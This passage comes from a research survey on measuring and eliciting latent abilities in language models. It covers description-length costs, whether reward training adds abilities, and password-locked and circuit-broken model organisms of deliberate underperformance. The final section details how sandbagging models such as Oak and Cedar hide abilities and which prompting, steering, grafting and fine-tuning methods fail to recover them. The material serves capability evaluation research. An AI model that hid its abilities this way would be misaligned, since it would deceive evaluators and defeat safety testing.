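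Li and Liu describe a model's range of behaviours as a landscape. Basins contain what the model does reliably, and tails contain complete behaviours that appear only after many attempts. Other behaviours lie behind barriers, because the model would have to take a series of unlikely steps to reach them. Some are so far out of reach that they never appear in the model's own attempts or in the available demonstrations. Training then has nothing to copy or reward unless someone adds new information.

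A better search can get a model past a barrier with much less compute. If a problem has 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole solution right about once in a million attempts. If a checker can test each step and let the model retry only the one that failed, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or 40 in all. The model's parameters are the same in both cases. Whether the solution is in the accessible support depends on whether the tester has such a checker.

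Li and Liu accept this dependence. They describe accessible support as a way of diagnosing what training did. They say it has no unique estimator and varies with the base model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the computing budget. A tester can still report a model's success rate under a stated procedure. If all n attempts fail, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 3/n. Showing that a behaviour is rarer than one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

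### How the training method changes the cost

A model's EDL depends on how it is trained as well as on what it had already learned. Donoway and colleagues give the example of cutting the learning rate to a tenth. The model then improves more slowly, so more of its labels take many bits to encode when it first sees them, even if it eventually reaches the same loss. In the invented example with six labels, the labels might take 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 bits in a slower run, before further passes bring the loss down to 0.3 bits per label. The EDL would then be 8.7 bits instead of 3.5, for the same model and the same data.

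A run that fails creates the opposite problem. If the learning rate is so low that the loss stays at 3 bits throughout, EDL is zero, which looks like an ability that needs no information from training, although the model never showed it. EDL is therefore informative only alongside the improvement the training achieved, and comparisons between models need the same training method. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training method as a strength, because methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. But a tester trying to find out what a model already had must also control for the method.

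Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reward training did to reach the same performance. With 120 trained parameters, reward training brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 95% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. A tester who tried only supervised fine-tuning would greatly overestimate how large a change the model needed. Larger models also tended to need smaller updates, so an estimate from a small model may be too high for a larger one.

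Even for a single training run, the cost depends on what the tester counts. Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters, which hold 208 bits. The training sampled four solutions to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, or 90,000 solutions in total. A reward of right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, far more than the parameters could hold. The run also needed enough computing power to write and check all those solutions.

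Task complexity does not include the work of finding a program. In principle this makes it independent of the training method, since C(T | model) is the shortest length that any method could achieve. But a short program may be hard to find, just as an eight-character password can take a long time to guess. An attacker who has to search for the program may therefore need to do much more work than its length suggests. But once somebody publishes the program, the next user needs only the few hundred or few thousand bits it contains.

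### Upper bounds

Every working program gives an upper bound on task complexity, because a shorter one may exist. This bound can be far above the true value. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss *BitDelta* (2024), a method that compresses the changes made by fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, which has about 3 billion parameters, this is roughly 3 billion bits. Their GSM8K training set takes up about 30 million bits. Storing the changed parameters would therefore give a bound about a hundred times higher than storing the data and repeating the training.

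Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining a few training examples with a few parameters that controlled how strongly each batch affected the model. This did not improve on their earlier results. They could not say whether those results were already close to the minimum or whether this combination was a poor one.

EDL tends to be too high for a related reason. A model that learns from badly chosen examples may need many more bits than it would with better training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares two ways of estimating how much information a model takes in. One adds up bits as the model trains on a fixed source of data, much as EDL does. The other changes the source during training, keeping it close to what the model can already predict while still leading the model towards the target. The first estimate was typically several times larger.

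The same caution applies to the random-parameter experiment in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. It also applies to accessible support, because a better search can only add to what a model is known to reach. Low costs are therefore more informative than high ones. If a 500-byte program brings a model to a dangerous score, the danger is real whatever other methods show. If the shortest program known is a gigabyte long, someone may later find one that fits in a kilobyte. A developer can use a low cost to justify stronger safeguards, but should be much slower to use a high cost to justify weaker ones.

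### Where to draw the line

Even after measuring how much a model must learn to show a capability, we still have to decide how little is little enough to say it already had it. The shape of the EDL curve is not enough to draw that line, although the curve falls from the start for elicitation and rises first for acquisition. In the case with many concepts, suppose a model already knows 90 of the 100. The 10 it has left to learn appear no more often than before, so the curve keeps the same shape and peaks at the same number of examples. Its height, however, drops to a tenth of what it was, and the total the model would eventually absorb falls from 300 bits to 30. When the curve rises, the model was missing something, and the total gives a better idea of how much.

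Most real abilities probably fall between the extremes. Whether the combined ability in the invented-biography experiments was latent depends on how "latent" is defined. On the cost view, the relevant question is how much training the ability required. It took about 50 examples to noticeably improve a model that already had the separate skills, and it would have taken more for a model without them.

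A developer can choose a threshold by deciding whom to guard against, such as a person with a few hundred examples and one rented processor, or a well-funded group that can produce its own data. The developer would then report the best score each could probably reach. The number of bits alone is a poor guide here, because bits can be much harder to obtain in some subjects than in others. A thousand bits of school mathematics are free online, but a thousand bits of unpublished laboratory results may be unavailable to nearly everyone.

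Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to models whose parameters anyone can download. If C(T) − C(T | model) is small for some dangerous task, releasing the model does little to make that task easier. This test is sensible because it compares what people could do with the model to what they could do without it. But it requires C(T), which Vergara-Browne and colleagues find difficult to estimate. They can show that a task is easy with the model, but they cannot yet measure how much easier the model makes it.

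## Does reward training add abilities or make existing ones more frequent?

Reward training can roughly double a model's score on hard mathematics. If it only makes existing abilities more frequent, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts at each problem, and its solutions should resemble the trained model's. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model fails in any practical number of attempts. If capability is measured by the effort needed to elicit it, the useful figure is how many base-model attempts it takes to match one attempt after training. If capability includes only what a model can do without task training, a rare success by the base model counts, because sampling doesn't change its parameters, but behaviour that appears only after reward training does not.

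### Learning from the model's own attempts

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind the one-example experiment. It weights each attempt by how its reward compares with the rest of its group, which often has eight attempts. For a group of G attempts with m successes, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive

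weight of a success = √((G − m)/m), weight of a failure = −√(m/(G − m)).

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it has a weight of about 2.6 and each failure has a weight of about −0.38. If seven succeed, each success has a weight of about 0.38 and the one failure about −2.6. For every token in an attempt, the algorithm calculates the parameter change that would make that token more likely and multiplies it by the attempt's weight. It adds up these changes and updates the model, which then writes the next group of attempts. All the tokens in a successful attempt get the same positive weight, including those in any mistaken steps.

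If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every weight is zero, so the group adds nothing to the reward signal. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups will contain a success. Over 20 passes through the training data, the model would make 160 attempts at the problem and have about an 80% chance of solving it at least once. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 15%.

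Other algorithms can learn from a group of failures. If a failure always receives −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did, training makes the sampled wrong attempts less likely and other responses more likely. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer half the time and the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. If penalties removed that wrong answer and all the others gained in proportion, the right answer would appear once in 500 attempts. Penalties help, but they don't indicate which of the remaining answers is right.

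Training on other problems can also help, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems may start to solve a hard one it had always failed, and rewards can then reinforce the new success. For the same reason, an update for one problem may make a rare solution to another even rarer.

### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six tests ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Other experiments used two coding models and one that answers questions about images. These three had already had some post-training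 before the reward training. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no solved examples.

The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Results on code and images followed the same pattern. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, kept falling.

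Reward training makes a model's output less varied. To test whether this explained the base model's lead at large k, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved a little but stayed behind. They got much the same result with six training algorithms, and with groups of 32 attempts instead of eight.

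A model given hundreds of attempts might also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the successful solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. Most of the base model's rare successes on GSM8K are therefore unlikely to be guesses, but six AIME problems are too few to support a conclusion about hard mathematics.

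The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. For this they also rely on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

For each of two AIME problems, one study collected 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained model, then measured how well the base model predicted them. The base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as it predicted the most predictable of its own.

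A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide the few that matter. If five tokens in a 1,000-token solution have a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the perplexity rises by only 2%, but the whole solution becomes about 300 million times less likely. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model gives the solution's tokens a high probability on average, but it doesn't show that the model would ever write the whole solution.

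Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward-trained version and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning, so it can supply correct solutions to problems that the model being trained has never solved, while reward training can reinforce a correct solution only after the model has produced one.

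### A few decisions along the way

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens that account for the gain from reward training, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

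The base model scored 13.2% when every solution started with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, with no other help. Inserting "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the way the trained model pauses to check, cut the score to 4.5%. Most of the tokens borrowed from the trained model in successful solutions were ordinary words. The benefit apparently came from using the right word at the right moment, much as the Countdown models mainly learned when to use expressions they could already write.

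These results fit the idea that the base model has most of what it needs, but it may have lacked the ability to make a few of the necessary choices. Zhang and colleagues also tried to match the gain without training, by sampling in a way that favours whole solutions the base model considers likely, but this did not consistently improve results on AIME. That is weak evidence against the idea that reward training makes existing abilities more frequent, because rewards favour correct solutions, which may not be the likely ones. The sampling method also left 22.4% of responses without a final answer, up from 12.2%.

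Reward training changes little inside the network. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) approximated trained models by a straight-line extrapolation from their starting points. The approximation predicted almost the same output as the real model for four reward-trained models, with a divergence between 0.04 and 0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models that had been through supervised fine-tuning. The reward-trained models seem to have kept using the features they started with. However, part of the difference may be due to how far each run moved the parameters, since a straight-line approximation gets worse with distance.

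Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, at 13 saved stages of reward training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions to GSM8K problems and trained linear probes to detect the mistakes from its internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage, with no clear trend. Another probe distinguished early stages from late ones at the final answer (0.93) but hardly at all during the reasoning.

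Unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@256 rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting figure suggests so, but the rise doesn't add support, and it amounts to only three of the 128 problems tested. They also saved their first checkpoint after 200 steps of training, so they could not see any earlier changes. The probes cover only one kind of knowledge, and a model could learn to plan better without getting better at noticing a wrong sum.

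### Training past the point of benefit

When a model's pass@256 falls, the model has lost more problems than it has gained, but it may still have gained some. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Suqin Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard reward training would lower pass@256 even if the model were learning new things.

Suppose a model solves a problem in one of its eight training attempts. If its true success rate is 1/8, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10^-15 of 1. Further training on this problem can greatly raise the single-attempt score but cannot noticeably raise pass@256. Only problems with no successes in training have real room for improvement in pass@256. Most updates go to problems the model already solves in some attempts. These updates concentrate probability on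 the solutions the model already prefers and may make rare solutions to other problems less likely.

One success in eight attempts may be luck. If the true success rate is 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23%. Suqin Yuan and colleagues allow for this by treating all success rates as equally likely before any attempts. On that assumption, a small increase in the success rate raises pass@256 about 32 times as much for a problem with no successes in eight attempts as for a problem with one. A model may also fail eight times at a problem it can solve. If it has a 99% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, it will still fail the first eight 87% of the time.

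To test the argument, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training was on problems the model already solved at least seven times in eight, up from 16% at the start.

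They also tracked individual problems. The base model failed all 256 attempts at 265 of the 976 test problems. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of these 265 at least once. By epoch 20 that number had dropped to 38, and the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports gains and losses closer in size. After training, its model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%.

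The losses are real, but many of the apparent gains may be due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem has not changed, a single success among 512 attempts is as likely to fall in the second 256 as in the first, so chance alone should produce about as many apparent gains as apparent losses. At epoch 20 there were 38 gains and 152 losses. Only three of the gains had five or more successes, a pattern that chance would produce about 3% of the time for a given problem, while 32 of the lost problems had at least five successes before training.

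A second experiment is better evidence for the researchers' view. They updated the model only on problems it had failed eight times, penalizing the failed attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two tests. Updating only on problems with more successes lowered it on the harder test. They then designed a training method that gives most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those the model solves at least half the time. It kept pass@256 within half a point of the base model's on three tests and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain is three problems, from a single training run. The method clearly prevents losses, but there is still only weak evidence that it adds abilities.

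### Rare solutions that disappear

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) uses "pass@k inversion" to mean a rise in single-attempt accuracy combined with a fall in pass@k at large k, and traces the fall to problems that the base model rarely solves. When all eight attempts in a group fail, training neither rewards the wrong answers nor reinforces the rare right one, but updates from other problems still change the shared parameters. If the right solution becomes too unlikely before the model samples it, training can no longer reinforce it.

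Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on competition problems. Average accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. But on problems the base model solved roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time, pass@256 fell by 39 points. This loss disappeared when the model was held close to its original behaviour on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and overall pass@256 rose to 73.0%.

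The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper's counts conflict. It lists an average of 654 rarely solved problems lost in training but only 201 lost among all problems, so one figure must be wrong unless they come from different sets. A simpler comparison supports the overtraining account. Stopping after 300 of the 1,000 steps gave the same single-attempt accuracy as the full run (25.0%) and a higher pass@256 (70.2% instead of 68.4%), though Zhou ran this test only once.

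### Hard problems, longer training and teachers

If most updates go to problems that the model can already solve, training on hard problems alone should work better. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared pass@128 after 512 steps:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
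| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved the range of problems the model could solve much better than training on easy ones, but the gains over the starting model were about a point or less. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell as the model forgot easier problems, but it kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved. Some rise is inevitable on problems chosen because a model failed them, since some new attempts will succeed by luck. It is harder to attribute to luck a steady increase over training that is larger than the increase from training on all the problems.

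Forgetting may explain why studies of longer training disagree. Nguyen and colleagues point to *ProRL*, in which extended reward training let models solve more problems on artificial reasoning tasks. If the base model solves almost nothing on a task, it has little to forget, so the score mostly reflects gains. On a familiar mathematics test, forgetting can hide the same gains.

Cai and colleagues used a teacher to help models learn from problems they almost always failed. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem, picked problems it solved very rarely or never, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of them. They then applied ordinary reward training on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds with each of five models, average pass@256 on three tests was 9.8 points higher than before training, whereas ordinary reward training alone lowered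 it by 0.5 points. Counting each model and test problem separately, the base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these.

This shows that a few dozen worked solutions can make reward training much more productive. It is weaker evidence of what rewards can do alone, because the teacher supplied some of the missing solutions and the main results include no model trained only on the teacher's examples. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the Qwen3-8B base model. If some starting models were failing to finish their answers or format them correctly, part of the improvement could come from fixing those failures.

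### Rewards without information

The best evidence that reward training can work purely by reinforcing existing abilities comes from rewards unrelated to correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the source of the 21.4-point gain must have been in the model or the training algorithm.

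One explanation is clipping, a rule that stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never reaches it because its probability cannot exceed 1. Without clipping, random rewards would raise and lower probabilities equally on average, but clipping favours what the model already tends to write. Qwen already tends to solve some problems in the style of computer code, which works well on this test.

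Contamination is another explanation for the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues showed that the same model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. A third group of researchers, who also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, considers the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

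Reinforcement can also strengthen mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained to match wrong, model-generated answers earned 149% more reward on average than when trained on correct labels, but its test accuracy dropped. The training apparently rewarded errors the model already tended to make.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do before reward training. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. Later, correct rewards helped but random ones had little effect. Later still, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. In the middle stage, the model had enough knowledge to benefit from reward training but needed real information about which attempts were right. A gain from correct rewards at that stage may therefore involve more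 than making an existing behaviour more frequent.

Wu and colleagues' results on freshly generated arithmetic problems support the same conclusion. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded the best score it could previously get from 16 attempts at each problem, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Memorized answers cannot explain Qwen's gain, because the problems were new. But Qwen may already have been able to solve them once in 50 or 100 tries, which 16 attempts could miss.

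### One success in 256 attempts

The dispute depends on counting a single success in hundreds of attempts as a sign of ability, but in mathematics that success may be a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and about 64% in 1,024. Code is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of checks by accident. Yue and colleagues found that in code, too, the base model overtakes the reward-trained one when both get enough attempts.

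Reading the solutions helps to rule out guesses, but a model does not always reach its answer by the steps it writes, even when those steps are sound. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. On 19 of 40 puzzle tasks, the reasoning affected the answer less after reward training. On tasks where it had little effect, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Some gains may therefore come from shortcuts that do not appear in the written solution.

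Even a genuine success is weak evidence of how often the model could repeat it. One success in 256 attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.2%. Another 256 attempts would almost never produce a success at the low end of that range, and would almost always produce at least one at the high end. Before crediting the model with an ability, a tester should at least sample again to see whether the success recurs.

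A model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it occasionally. Cai and colleagues calculate that this result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. If the model solves the problem reliably after reward training, the training may only have made a rare success common.

Whether a base model that rarely succeeds at a task counts as having the ability depends on what someone could do with those rare successes, and so, as with Codex, on whether the user can check the answers. Reward training mainly saves computing power for users who can check them, but it gives other users something the base model could not.

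### From small open models to frontier training

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have between 1 and 8 billion. The training runs are also short. Suqin Yuan and colleagues used 7,500 problems and 140 updates, and they say their findings may not hold for larger models or more varied data. Frontier developers train much larger models on far more tasks, and they rarely publish the base models needed for a comparison.

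A group of attempts that all fail gives no reward signal at any scale, but the effect on training could differ. A stronger base model solves more hard problems at least once in eight attempts, so it can learn from problems that give a small model no signal. Developers can also keep adding new problems instead of repeating old ones, which should reduce overtraining. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and tasks in which a model acts and sees the results might produce new reasoning. Their experiments tested several common recipes on particular models and do not establish a limit on reward training.

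Frontier post-training also mixes methods. If a developer alternates reward training with fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, as Cai and colleagues did on a small scale, the finished model may go well beyond the base model even if reward training alone only makes existing abilities more frequent. Evaluators don't need to separate the effects of the two methods to measure what the finished model can do, but if they use the base model's many-attempt score to predict the finished model's ability, they should not assume that score is an upper bound.

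### An experiment that could settle the question

Experiments with invented functions already control what a model has seen, but their tasks are far from ordinary mathematics or programming. A decisive test would use a base model with public pretraining data and about 300 newly written problems whose answers are hard to guess and easy to check, such as programs or formal proofs. Researchers would give the model 100,000 attempts at each problem, using several prompts, and select the problems it never solved. Its success rate on each of these would almost certainly be below 3 in 100,000.

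The researchers would then train copies of the model on other problems of the same kinds. One copy would receive correct rewards and another random ones. A third would train only on correct solutions written by the base model, and a fourth on solutions from a teacher. The researchers would save each copy at many stages of training and test each saved version with new attempts at the problems set aside, so that later forgetting could not hide an early gain. They would also include problems from a different area, because *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a strategy learned through rewards can fail on kinds of tasks not used in training.

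Suppose the copy trained with correct rewards solved some of the reserved problems in one attempt out of ten. Its success rate would have risen more than 3,000-fold, and neither luck nor a shortage of base-model attempts could explain that. If the copy trained on the base model's own solutions did just as well, making existing methods more reliable would be enough to produce the gain. If only the copy trained with correct rewards improved this much, the researchers could search the saved training attempts for the first use of each successful method. If a method first appeared about when the base model's success rates would lead them to expect, that would suggest training had reinforced an existing ability. Good evidence that reward training had built something new would be a method that appeared far sooner than expected, and only after the model had learned to solve other problems. Repeating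 the experiment with larger base models would show whether the answer changes with model size.

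## Which methods recover an ability known to be hidden?

A base model that fails a problem 256 times may lack the ability to solve it, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring that ability out. Researchers can remove this doubt by using a model organism, a model they train to have an ability that it does not normally show. Because they know the ability is there, they can tell when a method fails to recover it. Model organisms also stand in for future models that might deliberately score below their ability.

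### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models that perform well only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. To make one for mathematics, they started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a much weaker model, Pythia-1B. They first trained Pythia-1B to imitate the DeepSeek model's answers, so that it at least attempted each problem.

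They then fine-tuned the strong model on two kinds of examples. In one, the prompt began and ended with the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and the answer came from the strong model. In the other, the prompt contained no password or a wrong one, and the answer came from the weak model. The resulting model solves problems well when given the password and otherwise performs like Pythia-1B. A tester who doesn't know the password then tries to recover the strong performance, and the model's score with the password shows how much there is to recover.

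The researchers did this for five tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, answering MMLU questions, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and applying invented functions to short strings of digits. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability. The password is reasonable because it contains no information about how to solve the problem.

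### A few good demonstrations are often enough

Supervised fine-tuning recovered these abilities with very little data. On tasks with long answers, a single correct demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Krasheninnikov, 2024), a talk about the same experiments, reports that eight examples restored most of the performance on MATH. MMLU took a few hundred examples. An MMLU answer is only one letter, whereas a worked solution contains hundreds of tokens.

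Recovery depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their score with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they trained on. Performance on the code-explanation task also fell short, even with correct reference explanations. Training on the strong model's own explanations closed that gap, so the reference explanations were probably hard for the locked model to imitate.

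Training on one subject often unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from one part of MATH, the model did as well on the other parts as if it had seen examples from all of them. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered much of its ability in one after training on the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject.

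Whether training on one task unlocks an ability hidden on another depends on how the model hides it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a model called Oak, which hid part of its ability on just one test, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Training Oak on a correct answer to a reasoning question raised its score on such questions by 7 points but did not raise its score on the cybersecurity challenges. Another model, Cedar, hid its ability on many tests, and training it on one science question raised its cybersecurity score by 17 points. A tester therefore can't rely on harmless practice questions to unlock a dangerous ability that the model hides selectively.

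### Rewards without demonstrations

Testers may be able to recognise a correct answer that they couldn't write themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this situation with several kinds of reward training. The simplest was expert iteration, in which the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best attempts. They repeated this 50 times.

Reward training recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and code explanation, as long as the locked behaviour included enough correct answers to reinforce. On MATH, it did poorly when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves very few of the problems, and much better when the locked model imitated a stronger Pythia model. Reward training did not help when the locked model produced random tokens.

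Even this setting was favourable, because the weak models had learned from the strong model's answers, which gave the training some signal. A model with a naturally hidden ability might never show it during training. One remedy is to start with a few mediocre demonstrations, which often let reward training reach a high score in fewer steps. *Activation Flow* (2026) lists later work by Ryd and colleagues that combines weak demonstrations and rewards in the same way.

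### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. Usually, a researcher records the activity with and without the desired behaviour, takes the average difference, and adds it to the activity at one or more layers. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

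Prompting raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity challenges much less than fine-tuning did. The password added 13 points. Taylor and colleagues tried prompts with solved examples and 16 different system prompts, and the best result they report is a gain of 8 points. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration added about 35. Prompting helped even less with Cedar, which had learned to imitate the probabilities a weaker model gives to each token. Prompts raised Cedar's scores less than those of two models with nothing hidden.

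Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how earlier researchers did it. Let h be the model's internal activity at a layer, written as a list of numbers, and let v be the direction in which activity differs between the locked and unlocked states. Their method, which they call reference-grafting, replaces h with

h − (h·v)v + t·v.

The middle term removes the activation's component along v, and the last term replaces it with t, the average component when the model is unlocked. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, regardless of its starting value.

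In one model, the value along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved the value from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, a common way to switch off a feature, moves it only 29% of the way, so this model usually stays locked. Adding a large enough amount along v should also pass the threshold, so ordinary steering probably failed because of how strongly and at which layers earlier researchers applied it.

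Le and colleagues tested 11 password-locked models on school science questions. For five of these models, the table shows what percentage of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method recovered. A figure above 100% means the model scored slightly higher than it did with the password.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Grafting | Setting the value to zero | Adding noise to the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
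| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 102% | 98% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 96% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 98% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |

Across all 11, fine-tuning recovered 90–103% and grafting 94–101%. Grafting also recovered 99% and 94% on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' locked models, but only 44% on a third. When the hidden ability was writing code, grafting recovered 92–105% on three models specialised in programming. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39% and damaged the programs the model could already write with the password.

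The comparison is not quite even, because fine-tuning needs correct answers, while grafting needs no answers but does need recordings of the model in its unlocked state. Le and colleagues got these recordings by supplying the password. As few as two to five pairs were enough, and they could come from harmless questions. But a tester who can already unlock the model has much less need of the method. Without the password, grafting recovered only about 28% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge. A direction measured from recordings of models with a different kind of lock, a prompt telling them to answer wrongly, recovered almost nothing from password-locked models.

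These locks may also have been unusually easy to undo. The gap for Qwen2.5-32B was 98 points, so the locked model got at most 2% of questions right, far below the 25% or so expected from guessing. A model can hardly score that low without working out which option is right. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models imitated a weaker model, which uses less of the hidden ability when the password is missing.

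### Circuit-broken models

Hofstätter and colleagues also built models whose hidden abilities are harder to recover, by adding circuit-breaking to the password lock. This training shifts the model's internal activity away from normal whenever the password is missing, so the model tends to produce incoherent text.

Le and colleagues found that grafting slightly worsened the score on their own version of such a model, although the same procedure recovered 99% of the gap on the plain lock. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The testers knew the ability was still there because accuracy with the password was within 4 points of the original model's, and removing the circuit-breaking adapter brought back the plain lock. More data or a different training recipe might have recovered the ability, but a tester without the password would have had no reason to keep trying.

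Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. When Hofstätter and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap on their original circuit-broken model. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% once they counted only coherent answers. A tester who looked only at the letters would have greatly overestimated how useful the model was to an attacker.

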